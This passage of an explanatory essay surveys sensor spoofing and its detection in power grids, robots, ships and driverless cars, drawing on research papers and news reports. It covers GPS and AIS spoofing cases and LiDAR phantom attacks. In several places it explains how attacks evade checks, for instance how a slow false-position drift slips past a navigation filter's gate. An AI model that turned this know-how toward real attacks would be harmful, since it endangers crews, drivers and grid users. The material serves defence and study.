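A defender with reliable information from elsewhere can sometimes do better. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a small wheeled robot with a program that predicts its next position from its previous one and the commands sent to its wheels. If an attacker makes two of the robot's three sensors report the same false position, a majority vote rejects the correct sensor, but the prediction matches that sensor and shows that the other two are wrong. Over 20 experiments, the rates of false alarms and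 missed attacks both averaged below 1 per cent, and the program detected attacks within 0.4 seconds on average.

This is consistent with the limit, which applies when the defender knows nothing about the initial state, but the robot's program starts with an estimate of where the robot was before the attack. An attacker who shifted the readings slowly enough for each step to look like ordinary error would be harder to catch.

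### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

A wrong estimate does not by itself cut off anyone's electricity. To cause damage, an attacker might make demand appear to move from some buses to others, so that the operator reschedules the generators and unknowingly overloads a line. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks...*, argue that causing such an overload is much harder than earlier studies suggested.

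"N-1 reliability" means that a grid must stay within its limits even if any one component fails. Operators therefore leave spare capacity on their lines and schedule generators with a program that accounts for possible failures. Chu and colleagues took an attack designed with the simpler scheduling program used in earlier studies and tried it on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses. The attack targeted a transformer carrying about 77 per cent of its limit. The attacker calculated that the transformer would overload, but the actual flow did not change because the false demand did not affect any of the limits that determined the generators' schedule.

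They then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the operator's programs. Before the attack, 25 lines and transformers would each have come close to their limits if a certain other component failed. The attacker could overload 8 of these, mostly by less than 10 per cent, but only if that component did fail. Without a failure, no attack overloaded anything, even when the attacker could falsify the demand at each bus by up to 90 per cent.

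These attacks also required a great deal of access. One attack that changed the apparent demand at each bus by no more than 10 per cent had to alter the estimates for 250 buses and control the meters in an area with more than 800. In the earlier experiments, four meters were enough to create some error, but a large error in one place would be conspicuous. Spreading the error out makes each change less suspicious but requires control of many more meters.

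Chu and colleagues add that an attacker able to disconnect a line at the right moment could instead disconnect several and cause a blackout without falsifying anything. A real attack in Queensland, Australia, in 2000 was similarly direct. Fawzi and colleagues describe how the attacker broke into the controllers of a sewage system's valves and released a million litres of sewage.

The objection is convincing when the attacker wants to damage equipment, at least on a grid with plenty of spare capacity. In the test grid, no line was carrying more than 90 per cent of its limit before the attack. But one simulated attack made the operator believe that the grid could survive any single failure, although losing one particular line would have pushed another to 112 per cent of its limit. Storms can cause lines to fail, and the attacker could wait for such a failure. Attacks meant to manipulate electricity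 prices need no overload, and the study did not test them.

### Protecting meters

The most direct defence is to secure enough meters that the attacker cannot falsify the readings consistently. This works completely if the protected meters could determine the state on their own, because any nonzero c would then require changing at least one of their readings. The operator must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, though not every set of that size is sufficient.

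In the three-meter example, protecting any two meters is enough. If only the first is secure, the attacker can still change the readings from 5, 3 and 2 to 5, 4 and 1, which puts the estimate of x2 at 4 without leaving a residual. The 300-bus grid would need at least 299 protected meters, about 27 per cent of its total.

Because there is so much equipment to secure, Chu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the readings near vulnerable lines. Encryption protects a reading on its way to the control centre, but it does not help if someone has tampered with the meter itself. They also suggest setting a line's limit below its real one, so that an attack cannot push the line past the real limit. The operator then loses some of the line's capacity even when no one is attacking.

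### Replayed recordings

In a *replay attack*, an attacker records a system's sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back later. The attacker does not need to know how the system works. The readings are consistent with one another because they were once true. If the system normally runs in a steady state, the old readings also look much like current ones, so a residual test may not detect the replay.

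The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and came to light in 2010. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes how it sent harmful commands that raised the pressure in the centrifuges. Meanwhile, it played recordings of normal readings to the plant's monitoring system, so the operators had no sign of the damage. A replay does not require the attacker to know the equations, unlike the attack on a power grid, but Stuxnet's designers needed detailed knowledge of the plant to damage it.

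*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018), which cites Stuxnet as its motivation, describes a defence called *physical watermarking*. The operator adds a small, secret, random signal to the commands that control the equipment. Live readings show the effect of the current signal, so the operator can detect a replayed recording, which shows only the effect of an old one.

Suppose the secret signal pushes a temperature up or down by 0.2 degrees at random before each reading, and the readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The operator can't reliably tell from a single reading whether it is live or replayed. But the operator's program can take each reading's deviation from normal, reverse its sign whenever the push was downwards, and average the results. The average is about 0.2 for live readings and about 0 for replayed ones. After 100 readings, the standard error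 is 0.1, so the two cases are two standard errors apart. After 400, they are four apart, which leaves little doubt about whether the readings are live.

A stronger signal, pushing by 0.4 degrees, gives the same separation after only 100 readings, but it raises the variance added to the temperature from 4 to 16 per cent of the normal variance. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that a watermark inevitably makes control worse because it disturbs the equipment, and shows how to calculate an upper bound on the loss.

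Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the loss of control performance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem, balancing this loss against the speed of detection. Another option is to add the watermark only at intervals, but a replay that starts between two watermarks will go unnoticed until the next one. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) proposes building the signal from the system's earlier state, with a random delay. The paper suggests this could improve both detection and control, but describes the analysis required as very involved.

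A watermark does not catch the attack that Liu and colleagues described. If a secret signal raises x1 from 5 to 5.5, the true readings become 5.5, 3 and 2.5. An attacker who adds 1 to the first and third produces 6.5, 3 and 3.5, which still show the change the operator expects from the signal. The watermark survives because the attacker alters live readings instead of replacing them with a recording. A secret change to H would be more useful against this attack, because the attacker would then calculate with the wrong equations. Watermarking also fails against someone who can read the commands as the operator sends them and predict how the equipment will respond.

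### Testing several suspect sensors at once

The drone defence that Tian and colleagues published in September 2026 also works by making small changes to the commands. In their simulation, the satellite receiver and LiDAR were suspect, while the motion sensor and barometer were secure. The program allowed for three possibilities: a false satellite position, false LiDAR readings, or both.

The satellite receiver and the LiDAR both gave false readings. The program exposed the stronger of two simulated attacks in 0.7 seconds for the receiver and 1.4 seconds for the LiDAR, and the weaker one in 1.7 and 4.6 seconds. The test had a 5-second limit, after which the program would have left any remaining sensors undecided, so a slightly subtler attack on the LiDAR might have escaped. The number of possibilities also roughly doubles with each additional suspect sensor.

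The test can disturb the flight considerably. Tian and colleagues allowed extra accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared in each direction, about a fifth of gravity. The drone's planned path, a gentle spiral, needed only about 0.13 metres per second squared, so the test could push the drone about fifteen times harder than the turn did. That might be acceptable in open sky, but not beside a building. The limit also didn't guarantee in advance that the program could separate true readings from false ones. By their formulas, a limit below 1.47 would have been too low to ensure this, and only a limit above 2.94 would have guaranteed it.

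The test is also hard to time. In the simulation, it began 60 seconds into the flight, when the attack period started, because the sensor readings had begun to look suspicious. But the attacks were designed not to trigger an alarm, so a real drone might have no reason to start the test. It would then have to repeat the test throughout the flight, making the extra manoeuvres each time.

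## Ships that appear where they are not

A ship's position has fewer checks than a meter reading in a power grid. Most ships compute their position from satellite signals and broadcast it by radio, and people ashore usually rely on that broadcast to locate them. A ship can therefore appear in the wrong place on a map for two unrelated reasons. Somebody may have sent counterfeit satellite signals to the ship's receiver, in which case the crew sees the false position too. Or the ship may be broadcasting a false position while its own navigation works correctly.

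Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which the International Maritime Organization requires on all passenger ships and on other ships of more than 300 gross tons. A transponder sends the ship's identity number, position, speed and course at intervals from a few seconds to a few minutes. The message includes no proof that this information is true. Because the position normally comes from the ship's satellite navigation receiver, a counterfeit satellite signal makes the ship send false reports even when its crew is honest.

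A ship that falsifies its own location can look the same on a map as one whose signals are being interfered with. In 2025, the sanctioned tanker Xi Wang Mu appeared to be at a Hindu temple in India because it had falsified its location, according to an analysis that Reuters reported. That June, the tanker Front Tyne appeared to be in farmland in Russia while it was sailing through the Gulf. *Oil tankers near Iran appear to be in rural Russia as signals jammed* (Hirtenstein, 2025) reports that interference had affected nearly 1,000 ships in the Gulf since the conflict between Israel and Iran began. Both tankers' positions were clearly wrong, but hundreds of other ships near the Front Tyne had the same problem.

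### How a receiver finds its position

The satellites of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Union's Galileo, carry very accurate clocks and broadcast the time and their own orbits. A receiver compares the time a signal left the satellite with the time it arrived, and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

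The receiver's own clock is much cheaper, and an error of one millionth of a second changes the distance by 300 metres. But the error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown:

- measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

With three coordinates and the clock error to find, the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Governments publish the format of civil satellite navigation signals so that anyone can build a receiver, which also lets anyone build a transmitter that imitates them. The genuine signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive weaker than the background noise, so a nearby imitation easily overpowers them. The receiver uses each signal's arrival time to calculate its distance from a satellite, and it works out its position from those distances, so a forger can set the position by choosing when each imitated signal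 arrives.

A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can test whether its distances to them are consistent with one another. This test detects a single faulty satellite but not a forger who has calculated every signal from the same false position, because those distances are as consistent as genuine ones. Liu and colleagues' false meter readings escaped detection for the same reason.

A single transmitter can make every ship within range appear at the same spot. All its signals take the same extra time to reach a particular ship, and the receiver treats that delay as an error in its own clock. The receiver on a ship 5 kilometres farther away therefore computes the same false position, with a clock error about 17 millionths of a second larger.

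A ship's false position can be anywhere. Global Fishing Watch's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes ships that seemed to circle near San Francisco while they were in at least nine different places thousands of miles away. A false track does not show where the interference came from, or even whether the fault was in the satellite signal or the ship's position report.

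### From a yacht to a container ship

In June 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin took control of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes the experiment. The team used a transmitter on board to send false GPS signals that at first matched the genuine ones, then slowly changed them once the yacht's receivers had switched to the false signals.

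The chart display showed the yacht drifting sideways off its route, so the crew steered back. This took the yacht off its planned route while the display showed it returning. After several such corrections, the yacht was hundreds of metres to one side of that route, and no alarm had sounded. The transmitter was close to the yacht's antennas, which made the deception easier than it would be from another vessel, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how little the bridge equipment checked than of how easily a stranger could do the same.

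Interference in the Black Sea in 2017 was much cruder, with ships reporting positions at airports. Windward, a maritime data company, found two more episodes that year, each lasting for months. Windward's co-founder Matan Peled, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *GPS Spoofing Patterns Discovered*, concluded that the fault lay in GPS rather than AIS because many ships in particular areas showed the same pattern.

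All three locations involved airports. One explanation is that many commercial drones will not fly near an airport, so a false airport position keeps them away from whatever the transmitter is protecting. If so, the ships were not the intended targets. The research group C4ADS later counted 9,883 instances of spoofing affecting 1,311 commercial ships from February 2016 onwards, according to *New Report on Russian GPS Spoofing*. The false signals seemed to come from at least ten places in Russia, Crimea and Syria.

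A false position at sea is more dangerous than one at an airport, which no navigator would believe. In May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped from its real route onto a straight line that it never sailed.

The track is good evidence that the ship's receiver had a false position, but weaker evidence that this caused the grounding, because a ship of that size also carries radar and a depth sounder, and the track does not record what the officers were looking at. On many bridges, however, the chart, the autopilot and the AIS transponder all take their position from the same receivers, so an officer who compares their displays may find that they all show the same false position. Trade publications at the time described spoofing as suspected or likely.

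### Finding interference in the tracks of 367,000 ships

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels for wide-area spoofing. The data ran from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

The program first checked each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicted the ship's next position, assuming it would keep its speed and heading. The program flagged a reported position if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was on land. It recorded an episode when at least 70 per cent of the reports in half an hour were flagged. It found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

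For each episode, the program then drew a line from the ship's last good position before it to the first good position after it, and looked for places where lines from different ships crossed. It grouped crossings within about 50 kilometres of each other, a distance chosen to match the range of a transmitter on the ground. This gave 31 areas where the trouble persisted or came back.

Many things besides spoofing can make a ship jump on a map, and most of the work lay in excluding them.

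| Other explanation | Why Raymaker and colleagues excluded it |
|---|---|
| Solar storms | They cause errors of tens of metres, far below 5 kilometres |
| Signals reflected off buildings or cliffs | The errors are a few hundred metres at most |
| Jamming | Positions disappear instead of moving along a false track |
| A faulty receiver or transponder | It affects only one ship |
| Several ships sharing one identity number | The name, call sign or flag changes along with the position |
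| One ship falsifying its own reports | Its neighbours' positions stay normal |
| Many ships falsifying reports together | The median area included ships from 30 flag states and of 5 types |
| Confusion in crowded waters | In 22 busy ports, the program never flagged more than 1 per cent of vessels |

The argument reverses the usual logic of data fusion, which treats agreement between sources as confirmation. When the reported positions of ships from 30 nations jump sideways at the same moment, their agreement is evidence of deception, because independent ships would be unlikely to move together and a common cause would explain the jumps.

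Raymaker and colleagues graded 13 of the 31 areas as spoofing corroborated by outside evidence, 9 as newly identified spoofing with a distinctive pattern, and the other 9 as only suggestive. The total of 22 for the first two groups is sound as a rough figure, but the grades rest on the researchers' judgement, and much of the outside evidence concerns a region rather than a particular event. For example, earlier reports of spoofing around Shanghai and elsewhere in China support all six areas in the seas of East Asia.

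Five of the nine "new" areas are in the North Sea and the Baltic. The Baltic was already known for signal interference. The Maritime Executive (2025) described work by GPSPatron and Gdynia Maritime University in which several types of jamming switched on and off together, while spoofing made ships in port appear at false locations. The Baltic areas are therefore more likely to be real but less likely to be new.

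The most doubtful case is in the Gulf of Mexico. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues suggest spoofing, perhaps from a US naval test. A fault that corrupted only the latitude or only the longitude in a message would produce the same cross-shaped pattern. Anomalies near the Canary Islands also peaked on 31 December, and those at the Panama Canal occurred only on 31 January. These month-end dates would be an odd coincidence if the three areas had unrelated transmitters. However, the US government's public AIS data also show the Gulf event, so a fault in the commercial data alone can't explain it.

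Requiring matching evidence from several ships doesn't remove every error. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and found recurring trouble in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Haifa area, among other places. But in dense traffic, gaps in the data and false jumps back to port sometimes passed their filters. They concluded that AIS data alone are not enough to identify who or what is responsible.

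The patterns of false positions help distinguish deliberate interference from accidents. In the Black Sea, ships seemed to sail in near-perfect circles. The cruise ship Astoria Grande, on its usual route between Sochi, Istanbul and Trabzon, left a track so tangled that it was almost unreadable. Dozens of ships off Gaza appeared together at Queen Alia airport in Jordan. The researchers link the worst days of interference off Gaza to escalations in the fighting. This is plausible, but escalations were so frequent that winter that most peaks in interference would have fallen near one anyway.

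On 21 January 2025, the reported position of the bulk carrier Charmous in the Red Sea jumped onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan, as did those of at least 11 other ships nearby. The line matched the latitude of the MSC Antonia's false track in May to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same source, or at least the same settings, was probably used both times. If charts had carried a warning from February, the Antonia's officers could have known to distrust their reported position.

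The study makes a similar claim for the Strait of Hormuz, where it found interference more than a year before the 2026 Iran war nearly halted shipping. This is less impressive as a forecast, because the mass interference in the Gulf that Hirtenstein reported came in June 2025, only months after the study's data end. Captains can use such records to see where satellite positions are unreliable, but not to predict when a war will start.

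These figures cover only crude interference, because the method deliberately excludes displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes under half an hour and attacks on a single ship. It would have excluded the yacht on all or nearly all of these grounds.

### A drift slow enough to pass

A ship's own navigation filter has a gate far narrower than 5 kilometres. Suppose a ship predicts its position every second from its compass and speed log, then corrects the prediction with a satellite fix whose error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, and so a variance of 25 square metres. If the gain is 0.2, the prediction has a variance of 6.25 square metres, since 6.25 / (6.25 + 25) is 0.2. The residual for a genuine fix then has a variance of 31.25 square metres and a standard deviation of about 5.6 metres, so a gate of three standard deviations extends about 17 metres on either side of the prediction.

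A sudden jump of 100 metres falls far outside the gate, so the filter rejects it. An attacker who keeps sending the false position might still succeed, because the filter's uncertainty grows by 1.25 square metres a second while it accepts no fixes, and the gate widens. After about 14 minutes the gate would reach 100 metres and the filter would accept the false position, unless somebody had noticed the rejected fixes.

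A forger who moves the false position by 1 metre a second can start at once. Each update moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the false fix, and by the next update the fix has moved another metre. The residual grows until a fifth of it equals 1 metre, so it settles at an average of 5 metres, which is the size of an ordinary error. About 98 per cent of the false fixes pass the gate, and after ten minutes the displayed position is roughly 600 metres wrong.

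The gate fails because it tests each residual separately. A program can detect the drift by adding the residuals up, because genuine residuals fall on both sides of zero and tend to cancel, while a drift pushes them all in the same direction. Over 36 updates, the sum of genuine residuals has a standard deviation of 5.6 × √36, or about 34 metres, so a limit of three standard deviations is about 101 metres. The drift adds 160 metres to the sum (slightly less than 36 × 5, because the residual takes time to build up). By then the position is only 36 metres wrong, and the sum has a 96 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

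Slower drifts take far longer to find:

| Drift per second | Average residual | Time for a 96 per cent chance of detection | Error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 5 metres | 36 seconds | 36 metres |
| 10 centimetres | 50 centimetres | About 48 minutes | About 285 metres |
| 1 centimetre | 5 centimetres | About 3.3 days | About 2.8 kilometres |

The drift's contribution to the sum grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. A drift one-tenth as fast therefore takes up to a hundred times as many updates to detect, so a forger who uses a slower drift moves the ship farther before the test detects it.

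Even these figures overstate how well the test works, because they assume that all the other errors are random. A drift of 10 centimetres a second is about a fifth of a knot, and a speed log or an estimate of the current can easily be wrong by that much. Many navigation filters estimate such biases and correct for them, which helps on an ordinary voyage. During an attack, the filter would attribute the drift to the speed log or the sea, the residuals would return to zero, and the sum would stop growing. Bhatti and Humphreys reached the same conclusion about the yacht, that an attacker can disguise a false position as a slowly changing ocean current. Even 1 metre a second, about two knots, is a believable current in some waters.

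### Ships that falsify their own reports

On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop appeared in two places at the same time, near the Bosporus strait at Istanbul and about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case that October, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) summarises it. The Pirop belongs to Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry its oil despite Western sanctions.

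The tankers probably broadcast two positions because they wanted to comply with Turkish rules while still hiding from distant observers, and perhaps from Ukraine, which has been attacking tankers with drones. Turkey requires ships in the strait to broadcast where they are, so some tankers briefly switched on a transponder with the true position while another kept sending the false one. The false position would not have fooled anybody on the shore at Istanbul.

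According to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), at least 12 sanctioned tankers sent false positions from what seemed to be the same kind of device, and six of them appeared in two places at once. A ship's real coordinates shift slightly even at anchor, because waves and currents move it, but the false coordinates never changed, and every false position was fixed at 08:13 UTC. Ollie Ballinger, who analysed the data, suggested that somebody might be organising the fleet's deception. The shared time is good evidence of shared equipment or software, but weaker evidence of orders from Moscow, since 12 shipowners could have bought the same product.

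Some ships broadcast a continuous false track instead of switching AIS off, which would be simpler, because insurers and ports treat a long silence as a sign of smuggling. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably falsified their own positions, depending on how strictly they counted. One was the tanker Hyperion, whose AIS position appeared inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route had normal tracks.

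Anyone who relies on that reasoning will mistake a tanker that deliberately reports a false position inside a zone of real interference for another victim. They will also mistake a lone ship that somebody else has targeted for one that is faking its own position.

Some ships broadcast a false identity from their true position. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes "handshakes", in which a tanker passes close to a fishing vessel and the two exchange AIS identities. Afterwards there is still a ship at each reported position, so checking positions doesn't reveal the swap, though checking the ship's length would.

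Other tracks show voyages that no ship made. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. H. I. Sutton pointed out in *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* (2021) that webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. The following month, Bjorn Bergman of the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch reported false tracks for about 100 warships since August 2020. It is still not known who made them.

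The navies knew where their own ships were, so the false positions were presumably meant to deceive everyone else. A false approach to Sevastopol could be used as an excuse for a response or as evidence in a later argument about who had provoked whom. Five days after the invented voyage, HMS Defender actually sailed close to Crimea, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots.

A similar false ship appeared in November 2026, when a supertanker called Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker", seemed to pass the US naval blockade at the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts at TankerTrackers declared within hours that no such tanker existed, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Satellite images showed no vessel making the reported voyage.

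### Catching a false track

The simplest check uses only the ship's own reports. If they place a ship at the Bosporus at noon and 800 kilometres away a minute later, it did not sail there, since even at 60 knots the trip would take more than seven hours. Tracks that are too regular are also suspicious. In August 2024 the gas carrier Pioneer seemed to wait in the Barents Sea, tracing an ellipse so symmetrical that gCaptain judged it computer-generated. A forger can avoid both mistakes by copying an ordinary voyage, including its speed, and adding slight irregularities.

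Satellites provide evidence that the forger does not control. A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records their reflections, so it can detect a steel hull at night and through cloud. Radar images suggest that the Pioneer spent the week it was supposedly waiting on a trip to Arctic LNG 2, a sanctioned Russian gas plant about 1,000 nautical miles away, and left there on 3 August. Bloomberg checked the position given in the AIS reports and found no ship there. Either finding alone would have been suspicious, and together they are convincing evidence that the reported position was false.

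Analysts can also use satellites to reconstruct long deceptions afterwards. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) follows the tanker Skipper, which seemed to drift off Guyana from 27 October to 8 December 2025. The New York Times had published an image of it at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November.

If a satellite photographs an area only every three days, a ship can load and leave between passes while its false track shows it waiting offshore. Radar images show a ship's approximate length but not its name, so analysts may need sharper photographs to tell one tanker from its sister ship. If an image shows empty sea where a ship reported its position, the report is false, but the image doesn't show whether the crew lied or was deceived.

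Radio direction finding makes it possible to check the position a ship reports against the place its message came from. If two shore stations each measure the direction of an AIS transmission, the transmitter is where the two directions cross. Sometimes receiving the message is enough to show that the position is false, because AIS uses frequencies that seldom carry far beyond the horizon. If a station near Istanbul receives a message from a ship that reports being 800 kilometres away, the reported position is almost certainly false.

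Locating the transmitter exposes a ship that deliberately reports a false position, and it also reveals the true position of a ship that has been deceived about where it is, as long as a station is near enough. In mid-ocean, only satellites can do this. The method fails if the forger sends invented messages to a tracking website over the internet instead of transmitting by radio, because there is no transmitter to find. The absence of any radio reception is still a clue.

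### Defences on board

People ashore can wait a week to find out that a track was false, but a crew needs to know within minutes. The ship's equipment has to distinguish a counterfeit signal from a genuine one.

*Inertial sensors* measure a ship's acceleration and rotation without receiving any outside signal, so no transmitter can interfere with them directly. A computer adds up these movements to calculate the ship's position, which exposes any sudden jump in the satellite position. The calculation also adds up the sensors' errors. An accelerometer that reads too high by a ten-thousandth of gravity will put the ship about 180 metres wrong after ten minutes. Most systems therefore use satellite fixes to correct the inertial sensors, so a false satellite position that drifts slowly enough will corrupt the inertial calculation that should have revealed it. An attacker can exploit the same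 dependence in a driverless car.

Several antennas give better protection against a single transmitter. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while the counterfeits all arrive from one direction, and a receiver with a few antennas close together can measure the difference. A large ship could more simply compare two receivers, one at the bow and one at the stern. If they are 200 metres apart, they should compute positions 200 metres apart, but counterfeit signals from a single transmitter make both compute the same position. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could imitate the spread of directions, though this is much harder to coordinate, especially against a moving ship. Reflections from cranes and buildings can also distort the measurement in port, where a false alarm would be most annoying.

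Galileo has added signatures to its civil signals and began offering them as a regular service in July 2025. Each satellite attaches a short code, calculated with a secret key, to its data about its orbit and clock, and releases the key later. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key and checks that the code matches. It also checks that the key belongs to a chain that leads back to one signed by Galileo's operators. A forger learns the key too late to use it, provided the receiver already knows roughly what time it is. Otherwise, the forger could wait for the key and pass off late messages as current ones.

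The signature protects the message's contents, but the receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with every signature intact. If the rebroadcast comes from one antenna, every receiver that picks it up computes the position of the recording antenna, for the same reason that one transmitter makes many ships appear in one place. With more effort, the attacker can delay each satellite's signal separately to produce other positions.

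Signatures don't reveal rebroadcasting, but other checks may. All the rebroadcast signals come from one direction, which a receiver with several antennas may detect. The extra delay also makes the receiver's clock appear to jump, which a ship with an accurate clock of its own could notice. Signatures do make it harder to invent a position from nothing, but a receiver that falls back on unsigned GPS when Galileo is unavailable loses much of that protection, because the attacker can jam Galileo first.

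Signing AIS messages would stop strangers from fabricating warship tracks, but it would not stop the Pirop from reporting a false position. The certificates on cars' messages to traffic signals have the same limitation.

The remaining option is to navigate without satellite signals. Near land, a ship can use radar to measure its distance from a headland or a buoy, and a counterfeit satellite signal does not affect that measurement. The depth under the keel provides a rougher check. Neither method is much use far from shore over deep water. The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran as a source for ships' electronic navigation, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS. eLoran uses low-frequency transmitters on land, whose signals are much stronger than a satellite's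 and therefore harder to overpower. It is less accurate than GPS, covers only regions that build the transmitters, and could still be imitated.

A second source helps only if someone compares it with the first and knows what to do when the two disagree. In interviews that Georgia Tech (2026) describes, mariners said that many ships have no procedure for misbehaving navigation systems and no paper charts, and that few officers practise navigating by the stars. A large ship needs one to two nautical miles to stop or turn significantly, a distance it covers in three to seven minutes at 18 knots.

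## Phantom obstacles for driverless cars

A driverless car may have only a second to decide whether an obstacle is real, while a ship's officer who doubts a position has minutes to check it. But the car has more sensors, typically cameras, radar, a satellite receiver, motion sensors and LiDAR. Security researchers have made these sensors produce *phantoms*, obstacles that do not exist, and have made real obstacles disappear from the data. Few of their experiments tested whether a second sensor would have prevented the mistake.

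### From laser points to the brakes

A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions, times each reflection and records it as a point in space. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe how Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, gets from these points to a decision:

1. The program discards points that a stored map places off the road, and divides the area within 60 metres into a grid.
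2. For each cell, it calculates features such as the number of points and the height of the highest one. A neural network uses them to estimate the probability that the cell contains part of an obstacle.
3. The program joins the likely cells into clusters, discards clusters in which the network has little confidence, and draws a box around each of the others.
4. A tracker links the boxes from successive scans, which gives each object's speed and direction.
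5. A prediction program extrapolates those movements, and a planner decides whether to continue, steer around the object or stop.

Another neural network draws boxes around objects in the camera images. A single camera captures shape and colour in detail but gives only indirect evidence of distance, such as an object's apparent size.

Software can combine data from the two sensors at different stages. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and the program compares the bounding boxes the detectors produce. If the LiDAR detector finds a car where the camera detector finds nothing, the conflict is explicit, and the designers must choose a rule for resolving it.

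*Early fusion* combines the data before detection. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a common method, in which the program calculates which pixel lies in the direction of each LiDAR point, attaches that pixel's image information to the point, and passes the combined points to a single detector. Early fusion can reveal objects that neither sensor shows clearly. But it produces no separate camera result that could contradict the LiDAR, and the weight each sensor carries depends on what the network learned in training.

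### Sixty false points

Cao and colleagues tried to make Apollo detect a nonexistent car a few metres ahead. They sent counterfeit laser pulses into a stationary LiDAR, which recorded points at distances they chose. They first tried obvious shapes, such as a wall, but Apollo did not detect an obstacle. The laser could affect only a narrow slice of the LiDAR's view, too narrow for a whole car.

They then used their knowledge of Apollo's neural network to search for arrangements of points that it would mistake for an obstacle. With 60 false points, the most they could reliably produce, the search succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. A real car can return as many as a thousand points, but the detector grouped the false points with genuine reflections from the road, which made up some of the difference. It classified every successful phantom as a vehicle.

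For these tests, the researchers added the false points to 300 scans from a recorded drive in California. In Apollo's simulator, the phantom made the software plan to slow a car from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, a deceleration of about 1.2 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually manage. The simulator does not model physics and moves the car exactly as planned, so the result shows the braking the software planned, not how a real car would have stopped. Cao and colleagues did not test a moving vehicle, and acknowledged that aiming a laser at the LiDAR on one would be difficult.

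### Pictures that stopped a Tesla

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a real moving car. An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) helps a human driver rather than replacing one. When the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, a Tesla Model X running Tesla's Autopilot braked. In another test, an advertisement on a digital billboard showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. A second system, the Mobileye 630, issued false notifications in response to projected road signs.

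These pictures count as staged scenes because the camera correctly recorded light from a real road or billboard. The detector misclassified a flat picture as a solid person or a working sign.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suggest, based on the car's behaviour, that it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which one sensor's detection is enough. Tesla did not give this explanation itself. If they are right, the data contained the conflict between the sensors, but the software was designed to brake despite it.

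### False points in line with a real car

A stricter fusion rule might require the camera to confirm whatever the LiDAR detects. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) got around this kind of rule by placing a few dozen false LiDAR points in line with a real object, without tampering with the camera.

The method works because cameras are poor at measuring distance. A car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away fills the same width of the image as an object 0.9 metres wide at 10 metres, or one 3.6 metres wide at 40 metres. The possible positions form a pyramid that widens away from the camera, called a *frustum* once its tip is cut off. False LiDAR points anywhere in that pyramid fall inside the camera's box around the real car. The program finds that the camera and LiDAR both detect an object in that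 direction, and takes its distance from the LiDAR.

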